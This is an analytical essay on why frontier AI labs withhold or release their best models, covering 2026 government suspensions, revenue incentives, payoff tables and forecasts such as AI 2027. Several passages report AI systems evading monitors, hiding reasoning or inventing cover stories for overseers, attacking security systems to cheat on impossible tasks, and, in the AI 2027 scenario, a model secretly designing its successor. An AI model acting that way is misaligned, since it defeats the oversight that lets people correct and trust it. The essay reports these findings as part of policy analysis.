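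OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. In one set of tests, people or programs tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another set, the models were given very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

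Astra behaved better in these tests, but OpenAI ran them itself, and the model still complied with about one in twelve of the forbidden requests, which other safeguards must catch. OpenAI released Astra even though it had also become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

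Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got it first, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and API developers would follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to come later. The company acknowledged that the restriction would also delay some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

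### The June order and GPT-5.6

OpenAI delayed Astra voluntarily, but in June the US government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market three days after their launch.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which companies could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release (Fortune, 2026). On 12 June, Anthropic received a mandatory export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer.

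The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how someone could exploit a flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that every other model it tried, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the government published no evidence against it.

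Officials may have had broader worries. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites reports that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. One official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems. That would be a reason to delay any model as capable as Fable, whether or not someone had found a bypass. The article also raises the possibility that the administration simply wanted to hurt a company it disliked.

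On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than before.

OpenAI agreed to a similar request. The White House's cybersecurity and science offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 before launch, the first time the government had asked this of an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI began a preview with about 20 government-approved companies. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed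 them, including those who defend against cyberattacks. After further government testing, OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July.

A White House official denied that the administration had approved anything, saying in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. Yet a week earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that his office worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. After the June order, a lab would have been rash to assume that it needed no permission.

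### How the risk of recall changes the calculation

Labs now have to allow for the chance that the government will suspend a model after its release. Suppose a new model earns $10 million a day for 120 days, or $1.2 billion. An 18-day suspension like Fable's would cost $180 million in sales, and perhaps another $100 million from customers who leave for good. If the chance of a suspension is 20%, the expected loss is 20% of $280 million, or $56 million. That is less than 5% of the model's income, so the lab should still release it.

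The risk matters more for a small upgrade. Suppose releasing one would bring in only $15 million more than it cost. A 20% chance of losing $100 million in revenue because customers leave is an expected loss of $20 million, so the lab would do better to keep the upgrade internal.

Recall risk also gives labs a reason to consult the government before release. In this example, a 13-day delay like GPT-5.6's costs $130 million, ignoring revenue from preview customers. If the delay removes the risk of a suspension that would cost $280 million, it is worthwhile when the chance of suspension is above about 46%. These figures are invented, but a lab that has just seen a competitor lose its best product might well put the chance that high.

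Customers have to plan for a recall as well. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the June directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, it advised companies to find every tool that might send requests to such a model and prepare to block or reroute those requests. This costs money, and some customers will prefer to stay with an older model that nobody is likely to withdraw. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, complained in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

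Clearer rules, even strict ones, would reduce these problems. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It objected that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so recalling models over every narrow bypass of their safeguards would stop nearly all new releases.

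Staff may lose much less from a recall than customers do. The June directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but as the company described it, American employees could have kept working with both models.

### What employees told Axios in November

By late November, some people at the labs were discussing whether to stop public releases altogether. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

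Mills also answers a question that early coverage of the Riemann proof left open. Anthropic's mathematician had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude.

According to the sources, the companies had two main options. They could keep future frontier models for internal use only, or they could stop training new ones. Some insiders thought researchers would solve the control problem, while others thought the companies should stop training entirely. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) also summarises a compromise, in which a lab could sell narrower products for business or science that draw on a powerful model without giving customers unrestricted access to it.

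Anonymous sources can't tell us how common these views are, and "many" employees could mean a small share of two large companies. Neither company confirmed that it was considering an end to public releases. An OpenAI spokesperson said only that new safety requirements could slow releases. But the sources' technical worries are credible. They said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. OpenAI had already found a milder version of this in Astra, though mostly when testers told the model to evade its monitors.

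The sources said the models were difficult or even impossible to contain in the companies' own tests. If they are right, ending public release is a poor solution, because the models would still be running inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. A ban on public release would still prevent most misuse by outsiders, but only a decision not to train such models would address the danger that seems to worry these employees most.

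### The law is stricter about release

Most AI laws place their heaviest duties on companies that supply a model to someone else. Kwon and Casper compared how the main laws and one federal proposal treated internal use as of January 2026.

| Law | Extra duty on release | Duties that cover internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public transparency report on each new frontier model | A published plan for managing risks, confidential risk summaries every quarter, and incident reports within 15 days |
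| New York's RAISE Act | A public transparency report on each new frontier model | Much the same, but with incident reports within 72 hours and registration of large developers |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A detailed report to regulators on the model's abilities and risks | A general description of the company's safety process, and reports of serious incidents |

All of these laws address internal use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer can argue that hundreds of engineers using a model are only testing it. Unlike the RAISE Act, California's SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers.

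Kwon and Casper conclude that the EU's AI Act would cover most models that staff use for real work in the EU. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use", and a general-purpose model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. The exemption for scientific research is narrow and shouldn't apply to a model that helps develop commercial products. Even so, for a purely internal model, regulators would mainly see the general description of the company's process, not the detailed report.

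Regulators also find it hard to enforce rules on models they don't know about. Users, journalists and competitors can examine a public model, but regulators may learn about an internal one only if the company reports it or an employee speaks out. Staff can also retrain an internal model every week and connect it to more tools without a formal release, and under the American state laws the company decides when the changes are big enough to report.

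So far these laws give labs little reason to keep a model internal. A transparency report costs little compared with the income from a frontier model, and the large labs already publish long system cards. Anthropic lost far more from the June directive than it could have saved by avoiding a report. A lab must also still report in California and New York if it limits the release, because both laws count access by any third party as deployment.

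Two of the bills before Congress could shift this balance in opposite directions. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If approval took three months and staff could use the model in the meantime, the gap between internal and public models would grow by up to three months. The lab would lose sales while it waited, but its research would continue. Licensing could therefore make release safer while also increasing the advantage of internal use.

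The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, Hashim and colleagues report. According to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. If evaluators could examine models before companies decided whether to sell them, keeping a model out of sight would lose much of its benefit.

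In September, Schiff called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). That month, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation asked senators for mandatory independent audits and for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026).

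### Telling safety from self-interest

A lab may refuse to sell its best model because it fears hackers or because it fears competitors, and in either case it can truthfully call the model dangerous. We have to look at what else the lab does to guess which fear led to the decision.

Restrictions on a lab's own staff suggest that it isn't just protecting a research lead, since a lab with that aim would want its researchers to use the model as much as possible. OpenAI paused work on Astra, held back its largest training run and accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". A wish to get ahead doesn't explain these decisions well. OpenAI may still have had selfish reasons, such as avoiding another embarrassing break-in or a government order like Anthropic's.

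Anthropic restricted staff use of Mythos Preview much less than outside use. After a 24-hour review, employees were soon using it heavily. This fits Anthropic's stated reason, since a company that fears misuse by strangers can reasonably trust its own engineers more. But a company that wanted a research lead would also have given its staff access.

Who else gets the model also helps show a lab's motive. A lab worried about misuse should give early access to people who can reduce the danger, while one that wanted to hold back rivals would keep the model away from them in particular. Anthropic's partners for Mythos Preview were organisations that could fix vulnerable software, including Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work, so Google couldn't legitimately use the model to speed up its AI research, but a lab concerned mainly with its lead would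 hardly have invited Google at all. OpenAI likewise reserved Astra's most advanced cyber features for testers and then defenders, but it sold the rest of the model widely.

The timing of a release can also suggest whether danger was the real obstacle. If it was, the lab should release the model once it has better safeguards, not simply because a competitor has launched a model. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview came 17 days after Fable's launch, so Anthropic wasn't reacting to it, though it may have known that a rival model was on the way. A drop in the cost of serving the model could also explain the timing.

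Astra's timing is harder to interpret because safeguards and competition could both explain it. OpenAI announced the coming release just as Anthropic was launching updated versions of Fable and Mythos, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI had restarted its large training run a few days earlier, which suggests that it had finished important security work by then, but companies often have some idea of when their competitors will launch.

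Finally, the restriction should match the danger. OpenAI matched the two closely by withholding Astra's advanced hacking abilities and selling the rest. Anthropic at first kept all of Mythos Preview from the public, including its ordinary programming skills, but it didn't yet have safeguards that could separate those skills from hacking. Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research matched the danger less well, because they had nothing to do with hacking.

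On this evidence, safety concerns explain Astra's delay better than the desire for a research lead does. The fear that Mythos Preview would be misused looks genuine, but staff could use the model freely enough that a research lead could also have been a motive. Model 2 looks different from both, because Anthropic didn't cite danger as its reason for keeping it internal and no vetted outsiders are known to have it.

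## What pushes labs to release anyway?

Anthropic could keep Model 2 internal at little cost, since the model it was selling was nearly as good. Holding back a whole generation would cost a lab far more. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to buy much more compute than their current sales can pay for.

### Revenue and investors

Anthropic is close to breaking even on its operations. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, and its operating loss shrank to $693 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The S-1 filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

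Anthropic's future bills are much larger. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) put the figure at $518 billion in September, and Mowshowitz's later estimate was higher still. Even $518 billion is nearly eight years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing fast.

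Anthropic's new shareholders expect growth too. On 19 November the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. That is about 22 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

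But the listing also makes it easier for Anthropic to wait, because $81.3 billion would cover a long delay. And a special share structure leaves control with the seven cofounders, so shareholders who wanted a faster release could do little except complain or sell.

Anthropic's sales also grew while it held back its strongest model. Its revenue run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026). The public couldn't buy a Mythos-class model until June. Anthropic's older models were evidently good enough for most customers, and it was also short of chips.

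OpenAI has less financial room to hold back a model. It spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below its own target. This was reportedly due in part to the poor reception of its latest model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI was also struggling to raise $20 billion and hoped to list its shares in 2027.

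OpenAI isn't about to run out of money. A source told Forlini that it had $130 billion, which would last almost three years at the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026. But Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts its compute commitments at $750 billion through 2030. That averages $150 billion a year over five years, three times its current run rate.

A company in this position has a strong incentive to sell a better model if it has one. Yet if the employees who spoke to Axios were right that it had much stronger models internally, two months of flat sales had not been enough to make it release them.

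### A few months at the top

Dean Ball argued in June that labs earn back a large part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. In his essay, which Willison (2026) quotes, he warned that each week of delay was "eating into the narrow window" in which labs can cover their costs. He added that companies building $100 billion data centres are counting on customers worldwide, and couldn't pay for the centres by serving only the hundred or so firms that a government approves.

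Ball has a stake in the question, since he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was going to work for OpenAI. But the pace of releases supports his view. The investor Tunguz found that the median gap between improvements of three points or more in the best score on Artificial Analysis' index was about 3.5 months. A premium may last longer than that if the same lab makes two such improvements in a row, or less time if a rival matches the model without beating it.

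If the window is 3.5 months long, a lab loses about 7% of it with each week of delay. Fable 5's 18-day suspension would have used up 17%. This assumes that rivals aren't delayed too, but the government was holding up GPT-5.6 for part of the same period. A delay that affects every lab equally needn't shorten any lab's window.

The premium also depends on customers caring about small differences in quality. In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, Lambert (2026) considers coding agents the first large market where buyers will keep paying much more for a better model, but he still expects the labs' API businesses to decay.

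### Two labs with the same model

Suppose Lab A and Lab B finish equally good models at the same time, and each must decide whether to release now. A lab that releases alone earns $1 billion. If both release, competition cuts this to $400 million each.

A lab that withholds its model gets a research benefit worth $200 million. This benefit comes only from the chips and staff it would otherwise have used to serve customers, since its rival already has an equally good model. If both labs wait, they can still share the market later and earn another $400 million each. But if only one waits, its model loses all its sales value when the other releases.

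| | Lab B releases | Lab B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A releases** | A gets $400 million, B gets $400 million | A gets $1 billion, B gets $200 million |
| **Lab A withholds** | A gets $200 million, B gets $1 billion | A gets $600 million, B gets $600 million |

Lab A earns more by releasing its model, whether or not Lab B releases. If B releases, A earns $400 million by releasing and $200 million by withholding. If B withholds, A earns $1 billion by releasing and $600 million by withholding. The same is true for B, so both labs release. This is the equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing only its own choice.

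Both labs would be better off if both waited, but neither can trust the other to wait. An explicit agreement might break competition law, and a lab can't easily check what its rival has finished or when it plans to launch. With more than two labs, any one of them could end the arrangement by releasing its model.

A larger research benefit changes the result. If the benefit is $500 million, a lab should withhold when its rival releases, because the benefit is worth more than a $400 million share of the market. But it should release when its rival withholds, because releasing would earn it $1 billion and withholding $900 million. In equilibrium, one lab sells and the other concentrates on research. If the benefit is above $600 million, both labs withhold.

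The example assumes a rather large penalty for releasing late. If a lab could still earn $300 million by releasing after its rival, waiting would earn it $500 million in total, more than matching the launch immediately. Late earnings that high seem realistic for a lab with loyal customers or long contracts.

Now suppose that only Lab A has the model and that Lab B will need some months to match it. Until then, A can earn $300 million a month by selling it. Withholding the model would free chips and, in this case, also deny B a better research assistant. If those two benefits are together worth a steady $100 million a month, A should sell however long its lead is, because the total revenue and the total benefit of withholding both grow in proportion to the lead.

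The length of the lead matters if research gains compound. Say selling earns lab A $300 million a month, while withholding is worth $50 million in the first month, $100 million in the second, $150 million in the third and so on. With a three-month lead, A gains $900 million from selling and $300 million from withholding. The two are equal at eleven months, and A should withhold if its lead is longer than that. If the gains from withholding are twice as large, A should withhold when its lead is longer than five months.

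Leads of eleven months, or even five, currently seem unlikely. AI also probably makes research less than twice as fast, so compounding research gains are hard to see so far. Leads would have to be much longer, and the speedup much larger, before the benefit to research alone made it worthwhile to withhold a model.

### Google and LaMDA

Google announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021, but for the next year and a half the public could try only limited demonstrations. Two of the researchers behind it, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left to start their own chatbot company, Character.AI.

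OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The next month Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a small start-up's. But on 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot running on a lighter version of LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to its first public users in March.

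ChatGPT weakened Google's reasons for withholding a chatbot by threatening its main business, search advertising. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a public chatbot could have embarrassed Google and drawn people away from its search ads, with no obvious way to make money itself. Afterwards, people could ask a chatbot instead of searching, whether or not Google offered one. Google still worried about accuracy, but withholding its chatbot model, LaMDA, no longer did much to protect its search business.

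After a rival launches a model, a lab today might wait longer to release its own than Google did with LaMDA. LaMDA was of little use for building better AI, so Google gained almost nothing from keeping it internal beyond avoiding embarrassment. Anthropic's engineers, by contrast, get a great deal of work out of models that nobody else can use.

### Selling products instead of models

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from July 2026, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about leads. It argues that if one or two labs are far ahead, they should sell their models at a high markup. If several are level, models become cheap and labs should make their money from products built on them. A lab with a narrow lead, like OpenAI or Anthropic that summer, may do best to keep its newest model to itself and use it to build software that competitors can't match with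 older models.

Suppose that Lab A in the two-lab example can also build a product worth $600 million in total by withholding the model, because other software companies have to use weaker AI. The table adds this $600 million to the compounding research gains.

| Months until a rival matches the model | Sell the model | Withhold it for research | Withhold it for research and the product |
|---|---|---|---|
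| 2 | $600 million | $150 million | $750 million |
| 6 | $1.8 billion | $1.05 billion | $1.65 billion |
| 12 | $3.6 billion | $3.9 billion | $4.5 billion |

With these numbers, Lab A should withhold the model if its lead is shorter than three months or longer than eight, and sell it in between. Big Technology is right that a lab with a short lead should withhold its model, since sales would soon dwindle anyway. It favours selling with a long lead because it leaves out the value of research, which in this example eventually exceeds the value of sales.

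A two-month lead is worth $600 million only if the product keeps its customers after rivals catch up. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson argues that it might, because a company that owns the "user touchpoint", the software in which people do their work, is much harder to replace than a supplier of models. He expected Anthropic to offer more tools for particular kinds of work while restricting its API, and to justify this on safety grounds. The API half of that prediction looks wrong so far, since in November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 by the token for less than its predecessor.

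Big Technology also treats software companies as the main competitors, while in the two-lab example the competitor is another lab. This difference matters because a software company may be able to buy an equally good model from another lab, and Big Technology itself says there may soon be five to seven labs at the frontier.

A lab can also release a model publicly without offering it through an API. If Anthropic offered a new model only in Claude Code, anyone could subscribe and use it, but other companies couldn't build on it.

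Anthropic would find it hard to give up the API. Nolan reports that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half of its revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At the third-quarter rate, that share would be worth about $8 billion a quarter. The same three companies supply much of its compute. Big Technology concedes that hoarding the strongest models would probably "demolish" API revenue just as the labs were preparing to list their shares. The loss would be smaller at first, because customers could still buy older models, but it would grow as other labs' models improved.

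### Entering other industries

A lab could also use its model to compete in industries outside software. Suppose a model can save each of 100 insurance companies $10 million a year. If the lab sells it to all of them for half the savings, it earns $500 million a year. If it instead opens an insurance company of ordinary size, it saves $10 million a year, so that company would have to grow as large as 50 of its competitors combined for the model to bring in as much.

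Competition between labs would reduce the $500 million, but it wouldn't make the insurance company a better idea. Once another lab sells an equally good model, other insurers get the same savings and the company loses its advantage. It makes more sense for a lab to use the model itself where a few discoveries are worth a lot and the lab can keep them, as with patented drugs, or where an idea loses its value when everyone has it, as in financial trading.

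AI researchers don't usually know how to run an insurer or develop a drug. A strong model may supply some of that knowledge, since it was trained on textbooks and regulations and can help a small team learn a field quickly. The lab can also hire specialists. But much of what an established company knows is in its private records and its employees' heads. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, quoted in Stratechery, wants companies to turn this knowledge into their own AI systems and to be able to change models without losing it. Even an excellent model wouldn't give a lab another company's records, an insurance licence or years of clinical trials. AI research is an exception, because the lab already has the experts and the data.

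In other fields, a lab learns a lot by letting customers use the model. Accountants and engineers try things the lab's staff would never think of and notice mistakes the staff would miss. Thompson thinks real-world use is the most powerful source of improvement for a frontier lab and a major reason labs subsidise subscriptions. He cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a $200 plan could buy $8,000 worth of Claude use or $14,000 worth of OpenAI's Codex. Labs also subsidise these plans to win customers, so only part of the discount is a payment for data.

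A lab that sold only its older model would still collect some of this information, but it would see little of the work that only the newer model can do, which is where it most needs to learn. Customers may not let a lab learn from them, though. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all usage data for 30 days, including data from businesses it had promised not to keep any for, but it said it would not train on the data. Nadella advises companies to keep that kind of learning for themselves.

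### Political hostility to hoarding

Sam Altman rejected the idea of keeping the best models from the public in the same week that Big Technology raised it. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview, calling the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". In August, he warned that a handful of companies could end up controlling AI while everyone else lost their say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

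These statements don't bind OpenAI, which slowed down Astra the same month and limited its most powerful hacking tools to a small group. But they make it more embarrassing for the company to withhold a model without a good safety reason. Altman also has a commercial motive to promise wide access, because OpenAI sells to the general public.

Nadella's warning was about money more than access. If all the value in the economy went to a few models, he wrote, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". Thompson points out that Microsoft has a lot to lose if AI labs replace ordinary software. He also doubts the warning, because globalisation hollowed out whole industrial regions and the political system tolerated it, at least for a long time.

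Politicians could easily attack a lab that kept its best model to itself and used it to take over its customers' industries. But politicians also took Fable 5 off the market in June, so a lab can't win their favour just by releasing everything. The safest course politically is probably to sell a strong model widely and restrict its most dangerous abilities, as both companies have mostly done.

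## What did forecasts and researchers expect, and what has happened?

In April 2025, two publications predicted that labs would at some point stop selling their best models. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story about OpenBrain, a fictional American lab that uses AI to automate its own research. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a similar prediction in general terms. A few months later, interviewers asked 25 researchers about this possibility.

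Labs had been growing more secretive for years before that. Google, for example, announced its PaLM language model in April 2022 without releasing it. Secrecy helped a lab keep its technical lead, protect its commercial secrets and avoid regulators' attention. It also reduced the risk of harm or embarrassment if someone misused a model. The 2025 forecasts relied more on a newer reason, that a lab might gain more from using a model for its own research than from selling it.

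### What OpenBrain sells and what it keeps

In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain keeps selling its best models through 2026. Its staff start using Agent-1 in late 2025, and it releases the model to the public a few months later, after several competitors have matched its previous one. By late 2026 rivals are catching up again, and OpenBrain launches Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1.

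In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional lab OpenBrain first withholds a model, Agent-2, in January 2027. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, which comes from better training methods rather than more chips. Safety tests suggest that it could break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites these dangers, but it mainly wants the model for research. AI safety researchers had warned for years that automated research inside a lab could become hard to control, and OpenBrain uses their warning as a reason to tell the public less. A footnote adds two ordinary reasons for the delay, that further training is still improving Agent-2 quickly and that labs often take a few months to release a model anyway.

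Agent-3 follows in March and writes code better than any human. Because OpenBrain plans to keep it internal, the safety team worries less about misuse and more about the model's own goals. In July, other American companies release models nearly as good as what OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a weaker and much cheaper version. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the model may be working against the company.

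| Model | Pace of algorithmic progress | Staff get it | Public gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | 1.5 times normal, later 2 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | 3 times | January 2027 | No release in the story |
| Agent-3 | 4 times, rising to 10 by June | March 2027 | Weaker Agent-3-mini in July 2027 |
| Agent-4 | 50 times | September 2027 | No release in the story |
| Agent-5 (race ending) | About 2,000 times | November 2027 | Mid-2028 |
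| Safer-4 (slowdown ending) | Not given | April 2028 | Smaller version in May 2028 |

In AI 2027, release delays last months, much like the real ones, but the capability gap between internal and public models grows much larger because research speeds up. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional lab, makes algorithmic progress at 25 times the normal pace in August 2027 and 50 times in September. That adds up to about 75 months of ordinary progress in two months, while the public is still using Agent-3-mini.

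AI 2027 then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which secretly designs the superhuman Agent-5 to serve its own purposes. Senior officials get access to Agent-5 in December. The public gets it in mid-2028, when it already controls nearly everything OpenBrain does and it is too late for anyone to object. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, rebuilds from a more transparent model, and releases a small but still superhuman version of Safer-4 to the public a month after staff get the full one.

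AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives a best guess that the share of a leading lab's chips serving customers will fall from 33% in 2024 to 28% in 2026 and 13% at the end of 2027. Over the same period, the share used for research experiments rises from 4% to 35%. The lab has so many more chips by then that customers still get about 27 times as much computing as in 2024. A lab that was moving a growing share of its chips to research could therefore still look to outsiders like a fast-growing business.

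### Why Apollo Research expected fewer releases

*AI Behind Closed Doors* predicts that labs will increasingly keep their most advanced systems for internal use, possibly for as long as those systems are in service. Its main argument is that AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers, and if a lab could go from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions, its revenue from selling access might soon look small by comparison. The paper also argues that the first lab to reach AGI might take the whole market, in which case it should keep its models, and any information about them, from rivals until it has won.

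Apollo acknowledged it had little evidence that this was already happening. It cited GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI; Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI kept internal for more than a year; and a code-testing tool that Meta used on its own apps. An Anthropic employee had also said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

None of these examples clearly shows a lab withholding a model to speed up its research. OpenAI held back Voice Engine out of caution, and Meta used its tool for an internal task. The closest match was only a plan by Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence.

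### What 25 researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and included seven people from frontier labs, four who had left such labs, nine academics, three people from other companies and two from nonprofits.

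Seventeen of the 25 people expected AI companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. On the more specific question of what labs would do with a model that could speed up AI research, 20 people gave a clear answer. Ten expected labs to keep such a model internal, four expected public release and six had a more nuanced view.

These figures differ partly because the second leaves out five people. The first also describes a trend, while the second groups people by what they thought labs would do. Someone who expected labs to sell a weaker version and keep the full model could be counted in the 17 but still be in the "nuanced" group. At least seven of the 17 were not among the ten who simply expected internal use. Field and colleagues don't explain exactly how they counted the 17, so half is the safer figure to quote for what people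 expected labs to do.

They also counted how many interviews mentioned each reason.

| Reason | Points towards | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Limited compute | Internal use | 10 |
| Security, and fear that the abilities would spread | Internal use | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Public release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Public release | 7 |
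| Business model and company culture | Public release | 6 |
| Value of specialised uses outside the lab | Public release | 4 |
| Secrets would leak anyway | Public release | 3 |

The table doesn't show which side had the stronger case, since one person can appear on both sides, but people on both sides made arguments about money. A former frontier-lab researcher thought $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A start-up founder thought secrecy was less likely than people assumed, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue.

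The sample is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Only 14% of those invited took part. The interviewers found seven participants through papers on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interview plan also included a question about *AI 2027*, with a summary for anyone who hadn't read it, before the question about release, so the answers are not fully independent of that forecast.

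The counting has weaknesses too. Field alone devised the categories of reasons, and no one else checked how consistently he applied them. The team had Anthropic's Claude read each transcript and categorize the person's view on release, inferring it from context if necessary. The groups had only ten, six and four people, so a couple of mistakes would noticeably change the result.

### The forecasts against the record

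Mythos Preview looked a lot like Agent-2, a model built by the fictional company OpenBrain in the scenario AI 2027, but it arrived about nine months earlier than Agent-2 does in the scenario. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had a dangerous skill, kept the model from the public and used it for its own research. But Anthropic gave the model to partners within six weeks and published a long system card, whereas OpenBrain lets only about 200 employees and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do.

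Competition has also affected releases roughly as the story suggests. The fictional OpenBrain releases a model whenever rivals get close, and Anthropic seems to have put Fable 5 back into its subscriptions partly because of pressure from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the researchers interviewed expected labs to sell smaller versions of their best models, as Google did with Deep Think, or restricted versions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

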